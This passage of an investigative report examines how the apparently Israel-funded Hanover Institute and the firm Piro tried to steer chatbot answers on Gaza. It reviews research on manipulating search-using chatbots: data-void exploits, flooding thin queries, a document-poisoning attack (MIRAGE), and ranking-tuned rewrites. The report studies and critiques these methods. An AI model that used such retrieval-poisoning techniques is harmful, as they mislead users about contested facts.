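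The text itself offers some support. 404 Media called many of the answers "word salad" and quoted lines such as "The reframe is the denominator." The report on whether the Gaza campaign was unrestrained contains phrases that read like instructions to a writer. After giving two civilian shares for different periods, the Hanover Institute adds, "Cite each with its window." In the methodology section, it warns that certain figures "may not be restated as exact totals". It also mentions five types of source there but describes only four. The instructions might be meant for readers or for a chatbot that quotes the page, but they are more likely left over from a brief or a prompt.

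Hanover acknowledges using AI for some of its analysis. In its study of explainer videos, it states that a "frontier-model pass" read each transcript and picked out the contested claims. In a study of 1,976 news headlines, the Hanover Institute (2026) credits a chart to an "Opus codebook pass", almost certainly a reference to Anthropic's Claude Opus models. Using a model to sort headlines doesn't mean a model wrote the report, and Hanover's explanation for leaving out its researchers' names implies that people do the work. Hanover also reports that the claims that survived in the explainer study were checked by hand. People probably chose the topics and reviewed some of the results, but how much of the prose they wrote, if any, is unknown.

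## The optimization service, the platform and the file for machines

Before Hanover went online, Piro was already selling a service for influencing chatbots, which it calls "AI Story Optimization". In a July LinkedIn post advertising it, Rosenberg said that Piro finds where a brand's story is "thin, inconsistent, or missing" and then strengthens the signals that shape how AI explains it. According to Piro's website, as quoted by 404 Media, the firm maps the places models read, such as Reddit threads, YouTube transcripts and product reviews, and scores each one by how much it affects the answers. It then writes content "engineered for how LLMs evaluate credibility", a phrase Responsible Statecraft found on the site.

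Piro's sales page *Does AI tell the right story about your brand?*, online by June 2026, breaks the service into five steps. Piro addresses the page to companies and mentions no government. The table compares each step with what is publicly known about Hanover.

| Step | What Piro advertises | What is known about Hanover |
|---|---|---|
| Listen | Map what the models read and find where the client is absent | One report recorded which kinds of source ChatGPT cited |
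| Measure | Track the client's citations against named competitors | No known tracking |
| Create | Structured, verifiable content made "to be lifted into an answer" | Question headings, short answers, many figures and sources |
| Defend | Find and resolve damaging material | Reports that answer accusations against Israel |
| Orchestrate | Repeat on a schedule, and answer a competitor within a week | About a dozen new reports every few days |

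The third step is the closest match, but the advice is too common to prove that Piro applied its paid service to Hanover. In its guide to writing for language models, the business-software company Salesforce similarly recommends researching long, specific questions, since these show what someone wants even if few people ask them.

The evidence for the first step is suggestive. When Hanover put its 20 Rothschild questions to ChatGPT, it recorded the type of every source the chatbot cited, which is close to what Piro calls listening. Hanover also shares Piro's interest in old Reddit threads, which models can keep drawing on for years. It reported that part of a ChatGPT answer about another conspiracy theory came from a Reddit forum. But nothing in the report connects the test to Piro's service, and the test found no gap for such a service to fill. ChatGPT rejected the Rothschild conspiracy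 theory all 20 times, citing fact-checkers, an encyclopedia and official pages. A firm looking for gaps in the coverage of a client's story would presumably have moved on to another topic.

Piro tells brands that AI recommendations depend mostly on content they don't own, such as reviews, forums and publishers' pages, so improving their own websites will have a limited effect. But the only published work that reporters have linked to Piro's Israeli contracts is on two websites that Israel pays for. Calling one of them the Hanover Institute may be a way around this problem, since most users would probably trust an apparent think tank more than a page from Israel's Foreign Ministry.

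Piro supports its method with a single anecdote. The company says it took a brand that was "effectively invisible" in its category and, within a week, got an AI engine to feature it ahead of a much larger rival. Piro names neither the brand nor the engine and gives no figures, though it offers to run the prompt again in front of prospective clients. Even a successful rerun would be weak evidence, since Piro chooses the prompt and a narrow enough question has few competing pages. Such promises seem to be common in the trade. Seer Interactive's *Generative Engine Optimization*, a marketing agency's page about its own experiments, includes advice on how to test a case study that promises results in a week.

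Hanover's first citations came within about eight days of its first reports. That roughly fits Piro's timetable, but it would also fit ordinary indexing of pages that closely match a question. Other contractors have been no more forthcoming with data. Brad Parscale, a former Trump campaign manager, built an earlier set of websites for Israel. His team told Axios that AI systems were picking up its material but declined to give figures publicly.

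### The Res platform

According to Wullman, Hanover used technology built to get content cited by ChatGPT and other AI tools. The technology was apparently Res, made by a Seattle startup also called Res that names Nike and Intel as clients. Technical markers that Politico found indicate that someone built or hosted the site with Res. Politico also found an identical copy of Hanover's homepage on Res's own site, according to the passage reproduced by Communicate Online. The copy is stronger evidence than the markers, which could be left over from a borrowed template. It suggests that Hanover was a customer or that Res built the site itself.

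The AI Incident Database lists the "Res generative engine optimization platform" among the systems allegedly implicated in the case. Its editors worked from two press reports, one of them Politico's, so the entry isn't independent confirmation.

"Built or hosted" could mean anything from Res only serving pages that people prepared elsewhere to its software choosing the questions, drafting the reports and publishing them. The markers don't show how much of this Res did, who hired it or for how much.

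Similar products can automate much of this work. Relixir, a startup, offers to track the answers AI search engines give, find those that recommend a competitor, and automatically publish content to change them. In May 2026, the San Francisco company AirOps launched Quill, an AI agent that monitors AI answers, looks for gaps and outdated pages, and drafts new material. A person then approves the drafts, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

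If Hanover used a tool like these, that would help explain how 73 reports appeared in two days. But someone with an ordinary chatbot subscription and a basic website could also have produced them, so the pace of publication is weak evidence of what Res did.

The industry is already large. Profound, one of its best-funded companies, raised $96 million in a round that Fortune (2026) reported in February. By then it had more than 700 enterprise customers, including Target, Walmart and U.S. Bank, and said that some of them had become more visible in AI answers within weeks. Some firms also try to influence what models learn in training, which takes longer. geoSurge, which launched in December 2025, sells "corpus engineering", its term for work on how a company appears in a model's memory, according to SiliconANGLE's *Chatbot visibility startup geoSurge launches to help brands get noticed by ChatGPT*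 (2025). It is unknown whether anyone at Hanover had training in mind.

### What llms.txt is

404 Media also found an llms.txt file on Hanover's site. Such files describe a website's contents in plain text for language models, and 404 Media took this one as evidence that the articles were written for language models as well as by them. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI company Answer.AI, proposed the format in September 2024.

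The file usually has a title, a one-line summary and a list of important pages with short descriptions. An imaginary bicycle museum might write:

```
# Millbrook Bicycle Museum

> A small museum of bicycles made before 1950.

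## Key pages
- [Visiting](/visit): Opening hours and ticket prices
- [Collection](/collection): Every bicycle on display, with its date
```

Some owners add requests to AI systems. The Independent Center, an American organization that publishes research and commentary, lists its main pages and asks these systems to treat everything in its sitemap as the authoritative version.

Websites already had robots.txt, which gives crawlers instructions, and sitemaps, which list a site's pages so that crawlers can find them. The plugin *Website LLMs.txt* creates a newer file, llms.txt, which its developers describe as a list of a site's essential addresses that the owner can annotate and group. An llms.txt file can't block a crawler, and no AI company has to read it.

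### Whether the file makes a difference

There is little sign that an llms.txt file gets a site cited more often in AI answers. Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing tools, found no increase in citations, according to Respona's *What is llms.txt & Does it Actually Help With AI Visibility?*. Respona adds that Google doesn't use the file for AI Overviews and that OpenAI has not committed to using it. John Mueller, who advises site owners on behalf of Google, compared the file to the keywords meta tag, which Google ignores. Site owners once used this hidden line to list the terms they wanted to rank for.

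Another company in the field, OtterlyAI, found in a 90-day experiment that llms.txt accounted for 0.1 percent of bot traffic, according to a summary by AnswerShare. This is weak evidence against the file, because a bot needs to fetch it only once to learn what is in it, and on a site with 1,000 equally popular pages, each page would also get 0.1 percent. The Ahrefs result is better evidence because it concerns citations.

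Some promoters of the file disagree. *llms.txt*, a promotional post on the programmers' site DEV Community, claims that websites with the file "are already getting cited by AI". Even if they are, owners who add the file probably do other things to attract chatbots too, and the post offers no comparison that would separate the effects.

The way chatbots search also gives little reason to expect much from llms.txt. The file could help a model navigate Hanover's site, but the model would usually reach the site through search results. According to Dageno AI, which sells visibility software, Google's May 2026 guidance emphasizes ordinary SEO and valuable content that isn't available everywhere else. By that standard, Hanover's own studies of videos and headlines may have helped it more than its llms.txt did.

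The file is better evidence of what Hanover's makers wanted, but it is weaker than it looks because some website companies add it by default. Shazamme's *Our Platform Is Prepping Your Sites for the Future of AI Search* tells customers that the platform generates a new llms.txt each time they publish, without any setup. Curaytor, a marketing company for real estate businesses, told its clients in *LLMs.txt* (2026) that it had already put one on their websites. If Res works the same way, nobody at Hanover may have thought about the file, and the file and the platform would count as one piece of evidence instead of two. The choice of Res is stronger evidence, since its maker promotes it as a way to get recommended by AI.

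### When the client is a government

Companies use much the same methods to sell things. When someone asks ChatGPT for the best search-optimization agency for cybersecurity companies, a firm called First Page Sage consistently appears near the top, according to *GEO Is the New SEO* (Kapelke, 2025). The recommendation links to the firm's own website. First Page Sage has about 70 pages customized to get AI systems to present it as superior in various industries.

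Public bodies can also have good reasons to do this. A health ministry would want chatbots to find its vaccination schedule, and a page of clear questions with short, sourced answers might help. The methods alone don't make Hanover deceptive, but Gizmodo remarked that the product in this case "seems to be a country rather than toothpaste or laundry detergent".

A brand mostly wants a chatbot to name it. Israel only needs the answer to describe the war in more favorable terms, even if the chatbot never recommends Israel or mentions Hanover. The filings for an earlier Israeli contract, quoted in Ynetnews' *Israel to spend over half a billion shekels*, promised websites and content "to provide GPT framing results". Users can easily notice and discount a recommendation for a company, but they are much less likely to notice that an answer about war crimes opens by saying no court has reached a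 verdict.

Users also have fewer ways to discover that the answer was poor. A company that hires a bad agency on a chatbot's advice will find out within months, but someone in Ohio who asks how much food reached Gaza will probably never learn from experience whether the answer was right.

In a step it calls "Defend", Piro offers to "surface and resolve" reputational problems before they turn an AI's answer against the client. A hotel's problems might be complaints about its rooms, but those of a government at war include allegations of torture and starvation. Some of these allegations may be true, and a government has every right to dispute them, but treating them as a branding problem gives the writer a reason to play them down whatever the evidence shows.

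Piro faces a stricter legal requirement here than an agency promoting software does, because FARA requires a label naming the foreign client. There are also far more independent sources on the subject. When a user asks for a cybersecurity marketing agency, a chatbot may find little besides pages the agencies wrote about themselves. On Gaza, it can draw on UN agencies, courts, newspapers and human rights groups, so a week-old website should be much less likely to appear in the answer.

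## Why many pages on one topic can steer a chatbot that searches

A week-old website competes only with the pages that match a particular search, rather than with everything ever written about Gaza, against which it would stand little chance. Publishing more of those matching pages should give a publisher more influence over a chatbot's answer if three premises hold: the chatbot reads only a few pages for each question, the search selects those pages largely by how well they match the query, and the chatbot writes its answer largely from what it read.

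### A simple sampling model

Suppose that N pages already answer a question, someone adds m more, and a chatbot reads k of them at random. On average, the added pages make up m/(N+m) of what it reads. The chance that it reads at least one of them is

1 − C(N,k)/C(N+m,k)

where C(N,k) is the number of different ways to pick k pages out of N. The fraction is the chance of missing every added page. It divides the number of selections that contain only old pages by the number of all possible selections.

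For example, if there are six existing pages and four added ones, a chatbot that reads five can pick them in 252 ways, only six of which leave out all the added pages. The chatbot therefore reads at least one added page about 97.6 percent of the time, and on average two of its five pages are added ones. The table gives this and other cases, all for a chatbot that reads five pages.

| Existing pages | Added pages | Expected share of what the chatbot reads | Chance that it reads at least one |
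|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 200 | 4 | 2% | 9.5% |
| 200 | 124 | 38% | 91% |
| 6 | 1 | 14% | 71% |
| 6 | 4 | 40% | 97.6% |

The number of competing pages matters more than the number of added pages. The chatbot is far more likely to read an added page when there is one beside six others than when there are four beside 200. If fewer than five other pages exist, the chatbot always reads the added one.

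One objection to the first premise is that newer chatbots can read much more than five pages. If a chatbot reads 20 pages instead of five, a small site's lone page among 200 others has a 10 percent chance of being read, up from 2.5 percent, but on average it still makes up only half a percent of what the chatbot reads.

### Several searches for one question

A chatbot often rewrites one question as several searches, and each search is another chance to find an added page. Suppose it runs eight searches, each with a 10 percent chance of returning an added page. If the searches were independent, the chance that at least one would return such a page would be about 57 percent (1 − 0.9⁸).

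Real searches are not independent, because the eight queries come from the same question and usually go to the same index, where the same software ranks the results. If the index doesn't contain Hanover's page, all eight searches miss it, and if the software rates the site poorly, the page ranks lower every time. If the eight searches returned identical results, the chance would stay at 10 percent. If they amounted to two independent searches run four times each, it would be 19 percent. The chatbot may also stop early because its first results were good enough. So 57 percent is probably closer to an upper limit than to an estimate.

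### Data voids

The model favors a newcomer most when few good pages exist. In *Data Voids*, Golebiewski and boyd (2018) named this situation a "data void", which they defined as a search term for which the relevant material is limited, nonexistent or deeply problematic. Michael Golebiewski worked on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and danah boyd was a researcher at Microsoft and at the institute Data & Society.

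Golebiewski and boyd's simplest example is Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of roughly 500 people. Bing and Google both reported tens of thousands of results for the name, but the first page consisted mostly of automatically generated pages from weather, property and directory services. The N in the model is therefore the number of good pages that match, which can be close to zero even when the search engine reports a huge total. Golebiewski and boyd judged that a new page about the town could reach the first page of results with a little optimization. Few people would see it on a later page, since fewer than 3 percent of Bing queries led anyone to the second.

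Some voids last only a few hours. Hardly anyone searched for Sutherland Springs, another small Texas town, until a gunman attacked a church there in November 2017. Before reliable reports appeared, people on Twitter and Reddit tried to link the town and the gunman to the left-wing movement Antifa, and they influenced the first page of search results. Articles debunking the claim came later.

*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) adapts five kinds of data void to chatbots and tests each with invented claims that are false but harmless.

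| Kind of void | How it arises | A claim or term they tested |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking news | People search for an event before reliable pages exist | Small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were all red |
| New terms | Someone coins a phrase and writes the only pages about it | "Algorithmic sanctuary zones" |
| Outdated terms | Writers abandon a term that people still search for | "Heart balm actions", an old kind of lawsuit, with a new meaning |
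| Fragmented concepts | Different wordings for one subject lead to different pages | "Dual-proof login" for two-factor authentication |
| Problematic queries | Reliable sources don't address a loaded question | Governments use 5G towers to move people to the countryside |

They published a single page for each of 56 such voids and put questions about them to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. The planted page surfaced in 31 percent of 504 answers, so one page can be enough. But under the sampling model, a chatbot would always read a page with no competitors. The chatbots may have read some of the pages and left them out of their answers, but the gap still suggests that a page can easily fail even without competition. The pages also had the advantage that every question contained the planted term or claim.

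Hanover's questions fit these categories only loosely. "Was the Gaza Campaign Unrestrained Against an Undefended Population?" resembles a fragmented concept because it asks about a familiar subject in unusual words. Hanover's sister site IsraelFact asks "How Many Moslems Live in Israel?", using a dated spelling of "Muslims" that might match a few searches other sites miss, though the spelling could easily be accidental. The question about the Rothschilds and the world's banks is loaded, but it isn't a void, because fact-checkers had answered it long before Hanover did.

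Filling a data void is not wrong in itself. Golebiewski and boyd recommend it as the remedy, because removing bad pages leaves the void open for the next manipulator. Piro could likewise describe its work for Israel as supplying sourced facts where they are scarce. Whether that would be fair depends on how good the pages are.

### One question or 124

Hanover could have aimed all of its first 124 reports at a single question. A hypothetical case where people ask 124 questions equally often shows why it might not want to.

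If each question already has 200 good pages, publishing all 124 reports on one question reaches 91 percent of the people who ask it and nobody who asks the others, or 0.7 percent of everyone asking. Publishing one report on each question reaches 2.5 percent of everyone. If each question has only six good pages, one report per question reaches 71 percent.

Most of the gain therefore comes from choosing questions that few pages cover, and much less from spreading the reports out. On crowded subjects, putting every report on one question reaches more people than covering all 124 if that question attracts more than about 2.7 percent of the searches. A question such as whether Israel is committing war crimes in Gaza could well be that popular.

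The drawback of thin questions is that few people ask them. If many did, newspapers and encyclopedias would probably have answered them already. Golebiewski and boyd describe manipulators who solve this by using, for example, talk radio or Wikipedia edits to get people to search for a chosen phrase. There is no public evidence that anyone did this for Hanover.

Chatbots may partly solve the problem themselves, because they can turn a broad question into narrow searches. In an invented example, a user asks why antisemitic incidents rose at American universities, and the chatbot searches for "foreign funding antisemitic incidents universities correlation". Very few pages would match that query as closely as the Hanover Institute's *Foreign Funding, Protests, or Size* (2026), although the user never asked about funding.

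### Which of Hanover's questions were thin

Nobody outside the search companies can count the pages competing with each Hanover report, so deciding which questions already have many competing pages takes some judgment. Many clearly do. Any encyclopedia answers the question in the Hanover Institute's *What Is Zionism?* (2026). The Hanover Institute's *What Does the Documentary Record Show About Civilian Harm in Gaza?* (2026) competes with nearly three years of daily news. Responsible Statecraft also lists "What Caused the Displacement of Palestinians in 1948?", a question historians have written about for decades. Midlane's *Israel Is Trying to Game ChatGPT Results About Gaza and the IDF* (2026) quotes another title, "Who Is the Aggressor in the Israel-Palestine Conflict?", which must have thousands of competitors.

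Established outlets already cover much of this topic. The Washington Free Beacon's *'Reliable' Al Jazeera Is Top Source for OpenAI and Google-Powered AI News* reports that Al Jazeera is one of the two sources that leading chatbots use most on the conflict. The Free Beacon is a conservative outlet openly hostile to Al Jazeera, and it did the analysis itself, so the exact ranking deserves some caution. Still, a high ranking is unsurprising for a large news organization with years of coverage.

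The questions covered by the fewest pages are those that Hanover answered with its own research. Its study of the 36 most-watched Israel-Gaza explainer videos is probably the only page with those results, so a chatbot that searches for how such videos frame the war has little else to draw on. The same is true of its comparison of 20 campuses.

A third example is narrow but not original. The FBI recorded 1,938 anti-Jewish hate crimes in 2024, while the Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish advocacy group, counted 9,354 antisemitic incidents. Many pages report one number or the other, but far fewer go through the categories to explain the difference, as the Hanover Institute does. There are probably also few pages on the question in another title Midlane quotes, "Does Hamas Account for Deaths Caused by Hamas Itself?"

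An unusually worded title doesn't guarantee that a report will have few competitors in a chatbot's search. Almost no other page would match the phrase "unrestrained against an undefended population", but a chatbot would probably rewrite a user's question as something like "Gaza civilian casualty ratio", which many other pages would match.

### One study on several pages

Many pages from one publisher can also make a claim look better supported than it is. The Hanover Institute's report on whether anti-Zionism is antisemitism opens with a 2026 study by the psychologist Kent Harber and colleagues. Their statistical model, in which conspiracy beliefs about Israel and Zionists link antisemitism to anti-Israel attitudes, accounted for more than 55 percent of the variation between people in those attitudes. The Hanover Institute's *Are Zionism and Judaism the Same Thing?* (2026) opens with the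 same study and number.

Each report gives the figure at least six times. The report on Judaism shares five of its eight sources with the report on anti-Zionism and links to it under "Related research". It also discloses that Hanover took the finding from the study's abstract. A chatbot that retrieved both pages would have two reports that agree, but both rely on the same study.

Agreement is useful evidence only when the sources are independent. If two independent studies each had a one-in-five chance of being wrong, both would be wrong only one time in 25. If two pages repeat the same study, the chance that both are wrong is still one in five. The newsletter projectosint, which covers investigating with public sources, says a chatbot's answer looks better corroborated than it is when two of its four citations come from one operation.

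Repetition also spreads mistakes. The subtitle of the anti-Zionism report shortens the finding to "A mediation model explains over 55% of anti-Israel attitudes". A casual reader could take this to mean that antisemitism lies behind more than half of such attitudes, a different claim that does not appear in the body of the report. The same subtitle appears on the other page, beneath the link.

A user who sees two links to the same institute can notice that they share a publisher, but this is harder when the links lead to differently named sites, such as Hanover and IsraelFact, although IsraelFact discloses that Israel pays for it. Guerra and colleagues warn that campaigns with several pages or sites could create "apparent corroboration", but they tested only one page per subject, so they did not measure the effect of adding more.

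### What ranking does to volume

The sampling model treats every page alike, but search engines rank some pages above others. Their ranking software may rank a page higher if it closely fits the query, is on a site that many others link to, or comes from an outlet with an established reputation. A simple correction counts each added page as w ordinary pages, which makes the publisher's expected share wm/(N+wm).

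Some evidence suggests that w can be greater than one when pages are ranked only by their text. For *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) collected ten Google results for each of 1,000 questions and gradually added AI-written pages that combined material from those results. They ranked the mixture with BM25, a standard formula that scores a page by the query words it contains. When AI pages made up 33, 50 and 67 percent of the mixture, they took about 43, 68 and 81 percent of the top ten places. At 50 percent, each AI page counted for roughly two ordinary ones.

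This supports the second premise, but BM25 doesn't account for a site's age or reputation, which probably make w much less than one for a new website. If w were 0.1, four Hanover pages beside six others would make up about 6 percent of what the chatbot reads, instead of 40 percent. If a question had 200 other pages, all 124 Hanover reports together would also make up about 6 percent.

In the live test by Guerra and colleagues, the host site mattered most. Planted pages surfaced in 56 percent of answers when they were on an established site more than six years old, and in 29 percent when they were on new sites that the researchers had submitted to Google by hand, page by page. Pages on new sites never surfaced when the researchers left search engines to find them. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of age, links and indexing, but it suggests that even a large number of pages won't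 influence chatbots if search engines don't pick them up. Search engines had evidently picked up Hanover's pages by mid-August, when Politico found chatbots citing the institute.

A publisher could try to make up for a low w by publishing more pages, which AI makes cheap to produce. This works poorly when the pages all address one question, because search engines commonly filter out near-duplicates, and 124 reports on the same question would inevitably repeat one another. Search engines may also limit how many results come from one site. Reports on 124 different questions largely avoid both problems, since each needs to appear only once, in the results for its own question.

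The effect is harder to test on subjects that already have heavy coverage. Guerra and colleagues tied one invented claim to the Epstein case, and it appeared in one of nine answers. That is below their overall rate, but the claim was deliberately absurd and nine answers is a very small sample. They also cite research that attributed chatbots' references to Kremlin-linked sites to data voids rather than to flooding the web.

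### From reading to writing

The third premise, that a chatbot writes largely from what it reads, is also only partly true. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, AI-written pages eventually supplied about 87 percent of the citations when BM25 ranked the pages. The accuracy of the answers stayed at about 68 percent because the new pages mostly repeated correct information from the old ones. If a Hanover report repeats what Reuters or the UN has already published, a chatbot might cite Hanover without telling the user anything different. A test of accuracy would not show, however, whether the emphasis of the answers had changed.

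Chatbots can also ignore much of what a search returns. In a second experiment, Yu and colleagues tested clickbait pages in which a model had replaced facts with plausible errors. When BM25 ranked the results, these pages took up to 24 percent of the top ten places but no more than half a percent of the citations. When a language model ranked them, almost none reached the top ten. The ranking model may have rejected them for being clickbait rather than for their errors, because the pages did not draw on the original results and probably matched the questions less well. Hanover's reports are more like the pages in the first experiment, since they are fluent and mostly assembled from real sources.

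A single misleading document can sway a chatbot even when correct documents outnumber it. *MIRAGE* (2025) describes an attack in which researchers planted one misleading document in a biomedical collection, from which the system retrieved five documents per question. The attack succeeded 78 percent of the time when the collection held one correct document, and 63 percent of the time when it held five. The researchers had engineered their document to mislead, so this was a harsher test than an ordinary web page would be. But if one document can mislead a system that often despite five correct ones, publishing more good pages, as Golebiewski and boyd recommend, may be only a partial defense.

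## What controlled experiments show about winning citations

Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a critical survey of 45 studies, writes a page's chance of a citation as a product of three steps:

P(cite) = P(search) × P(retrieve, given a search) × P(cite, given retrieval)

Most experimenters set the first two factors to 1 by giving the model a fixed set of documents that includes the page they are testing. *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) calls this the standard way to compare GEO methods. This setup compares two versions of a page fairly, but it leaves out the stages where a new website is most likely to fail.

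The omission matters when someone uses an experimental gain to promise more citations. Suppose better writing raises the last factor from 20 to 28 percent, a 40 percent improvement. In one study that Martinez reviewed, ChatGPT did not search at all in 57.8 percent of runs. If we assume that it searches about half the time and that the search returns the page one time in 20, the overall chance of a citation rises from 0.5 to 0.7 percent. The page would be cited in two more answers per thousand.

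### Retrieval and page features

Two papers from October 2026 study retrieval directly. *What Drives AI Citations?* (Chen and Koudas, 2026) uses 158,099 answers, containing 468,037 citations, collected from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity over 90 days. Most of the questions were about home internet service in the United States, and the rest were about a niche category of business software.

The apparent benefits of several GEO techniques, including blocks of frequently asked questions, summary boxes, author names and machine-readable labels, disappeared when Chen and Koudas compared pages only with others on the same website. Across the home-internet data, pages with an FAQ block had 18.1 percent more citations than pages without one, but heavily cited websites use these blocks more, on 43 percent of their pages against 23 percent for the least-cited sites. Within the same website, pages with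 an FAQ block had 3.4 percent fewer citations, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

The only factor that held up was how closely a page matched the questions people asked. Pages whose best-matching paragraph was one standard deviation closer to a question had 15.5 percent more citations, and pages whose title was one standard deviation closer had 14.1 percent more. Both effects were larger on third-party sites, which had no product of their own in the comparison. A closer title made no difference in ChatGPT, which Chen and Koudas attribute to ChatGPT rewriting questions into its own searches.

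Even so, all the page features together explained only 2.8 percent of the variation in ChatGPT's citations between pages of the same site, while retrieval explained 32 percent. To measure retrieval, Chen and Koudas sent the home-internet questions again through OpenAI's developer interface, which returns the ranked list of pages each search found. ChatGPT consulted 26 pages per question and cited three. It cited 43.8 percent of the pages at the top of its list but only 3.5 percent of those in places 11 to 20.

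Ranking well on Google helped little, since 97 percent of the pages ChatGPT retrieved were missing from Google's top 50 for the same searches. That is mildly encouraging for a new site like Hanover, which would struggle to outrank the BBC on Google. But nobody outside OpenAI knows what makes a page rank well in ChatGPT's searches. Citations also changed over the 90 days, so a page that ChatGPT cites often in August may no longer be cited often by October.

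Chen and Koudas got these results from small, cheap models (GPT-5.4 nano in ChatGPT's case) through developer interfaces, and consumer versions may behave differently. For *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded responses from the consumer version of ChatGPT. They took 80 questions from real users, half in English and half in Chinese, and put each to two ChatGPT models 20 times. They also tested two other models on fewer questions.

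| ChatGPT model | Searches per answer | Main pages found | Pages cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 1.1 | 19 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 1.5 | 23 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking (30 questions) | 11.8 | 74 | 7.8 |

The slower "Thinking" model found about three times as many pages as GPT-5.5 Instant but cited only about one more. A model that searches more extensively is therefore more likely to find an obscure page, but not much more likely to link to it after finding it.

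In the searches that Jiang and colleagues could observe, GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5 never copied the user's question word for word. For each model, more than 40 percent of the pages it found appeared in only one of the 20 runs of a question. Pages that appeared in more runs were somewhat more likely to be cited when they appeared.

### Rewritten pages on the live web

*Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent test of GEO methods on current chatbots. Kong and colleagues invented 80 brands in obscure product categories and published six pages for each on a public website. The six products had the same specifications and almost the same price. One page used template text, and they rewrote each of the others with a different GEO method. They then asked ChatGPT (running GPT-6), Gemini and Grok to read all six and rank them.

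CORE, a method that repeatedly revises a text according to how a model ranks it, beat the other methods by a wide margin. The page it revised came first for 76 percent of brands on ChatGPT, 68 percent on Grok and 66 percent on Gemini, compared with 17 percent expected by chance. Wording alone can therefore change what a current chatbot recommends.

The size of the effect is much less certain. Before the test, Kong and colleagues had used ChatGPT's rankings to improve the CORE pages that were losing, so the pages were already tuned to one of the chatbots used in the test. The order of the links also mattered. On ChatGPT, CORE's share of first places was 74 percent with the links in one fixed order and 94 percent with the order reversed. On Gemini, it was 83 percent when the order varied from brand to brand but below 30 percent in both fixed orders. Position alone can't easily explain that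 drop, because CORE was last in one of those orders and first in the other.

The three chatbots also often disagreed, with any two picking the same winner for only about half to two-thirds of the brands. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which received the text directly and had no web access, usually put CORE last and favored the plain template page. A publisher who tunes pages for one chatbot may gain nothing on another, or do worse there.

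Above all, Kong and colleagues gave the chatbots the pages' addresses, so the chatbots did not have to find them on the live web. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) reports on pages that ChatGPT had retrieved but not cited. The researchers explicitly told ChatGPT to fetch each page, so it did not have to find them either. It cited 48 percent of the rewritten pages and 39 percent of the originals, but with only 160 questions, some of that difference could be luck.

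An experiment called SAGEO Arena, which Martinez summarizes, included the missing stages. Its researchers built their own search system over 171,003 documents and ran 2,700 queries. Rewriting the body of a page made it about 9 percent less likely to appear in the top 20 results and cut its final citations by 6 percent. The rewriting rules from *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) had beaten earlier GEO methods in tests with supplied documents, but they could cause even larger losses here. A rewrite can evidently help a page once the model writing the answer has it, while making the page harder to find.

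Martinez also describes a rare study of real traffic. After a company optimized some pages of its website, visits to those pages from ChatGPT rose 5.7-fold, but visits to the pages it had left alone also rose 3.5-fold over the same period because more people were using ChatGPT. The remaining difference might be a real effect, though one of the study's checks could not rule out chance. Piro's own success story includes no comparison with unoptimized pages.

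### Statistics, quotations and sources

Much of the advice that GEO firms sell goes back to *GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, 2023), the paper that gave the field its name. The researchers took the top five Google results for each of about 1,000 test questions, rewrote one of them, and had GPT-3.5 answer the question from those five pages. They measured the share of each answer's words that was credited to the rewritten page, giving more weight to words near the beginning.

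An unedited page had a share of 19.3 percent. Adding quotations raised this to 27.2 percent, adding statistics to 25.2 and adding references to 24.6, while stuffing the page with search keywords lowered it to 17.7. The widely repeated claim that GEO improves visibility by "up to 40%" comes from the quotation result. Adding statistics worked best on questions about law and government, debates and matters of opinion, and most of what Hanover publishes falls into these categories.

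Two years later, *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested most of the same edits on more than 1,900 questions and 16,000 documents. It used newer models, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and measured how early in the answer the model cited the edited document. None of the edits helped with Claude. With GPT-4o mini, only three of 54 combinations of edit and subject brought a significant improvement, all of them in product recommendations and none in question answering.

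On debate questions, adding statistics to a document moved its citation in GPT-4o mini's answers back by 0.80 places on average. Across 142 questions, that shift is far too large to be chance, and the result for Claude was almost identical. Moving an unedited document to the top of the list the model read brought its citation forward by 1.54 places.

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) tested which answer a model gives when its sources conflict. They collected web paragraphs that answered yes or no to contentious questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave a model one paragraph from each side and recorded its answer. Adding scientific references to a paragraph, or giving it a more neutral tone, either made no difference or made it less persuasive. Making the paragraph more obviously about the question made it considerably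 more persuasive, even when the edit added no evidence.

| Study | Models | What counts as success | Effect of statistics or references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggarwal and colleagues | GPT-3.5, Perplexity | A larger, earlier share of the answer's words | Clear gains |
| Puerto and colleagues | GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku | An earlier citation | No gain, and statistics often hurt |
| Wan and colleagues | GPT-4, Claude Instant, three open models | The answer takes the page's side | No gain from references |

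The disagreement is partly about what to measure. A model can write three sentences about a page full of numbers and still cite two other pages first. It can also repeat a page's figures and reject its conclusion. The amount of text about a page may be the right measure for a company that wants attention, but Wan and colleagues' measure, whether the model accepts the page's conclusion, is much closer to the goal of a government that wants people to think differently about a war.

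Puerto and colleagues go further and say that the two papers don't really conflict, because Aggarwal and colleagues' scores generally fell once they took position into account. The published numbers seem to contradict this, since the position-weighted score for quotations is 27.2 percent, well above the 19.3 percent for unedited pages. Something besides the measure must contribute to the difference between the papers, probably including the models. GPT-3.5 was already old by 2025, and adding a few figures to a page may have less effect on newer models.

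The quality of the added material may also matter. Aggarwal and colleagues had a language model write the additions, with few safeguards against false claims. In one example, it added an unsourced claim of "a staggering 70%" increase in the use of robots to an article. Kong and colleagues used the same method in 2026, and all 80 product descriptions it produced contained numbers that the specifications did not support. Those pages still ranked above the plain template on all three chatbots, but so did nearly every other kind of rewrite. Most of Hanover's figures come from real sources, but researchers have hardly tested whether accurate, relevant statistics work better than invented ones.

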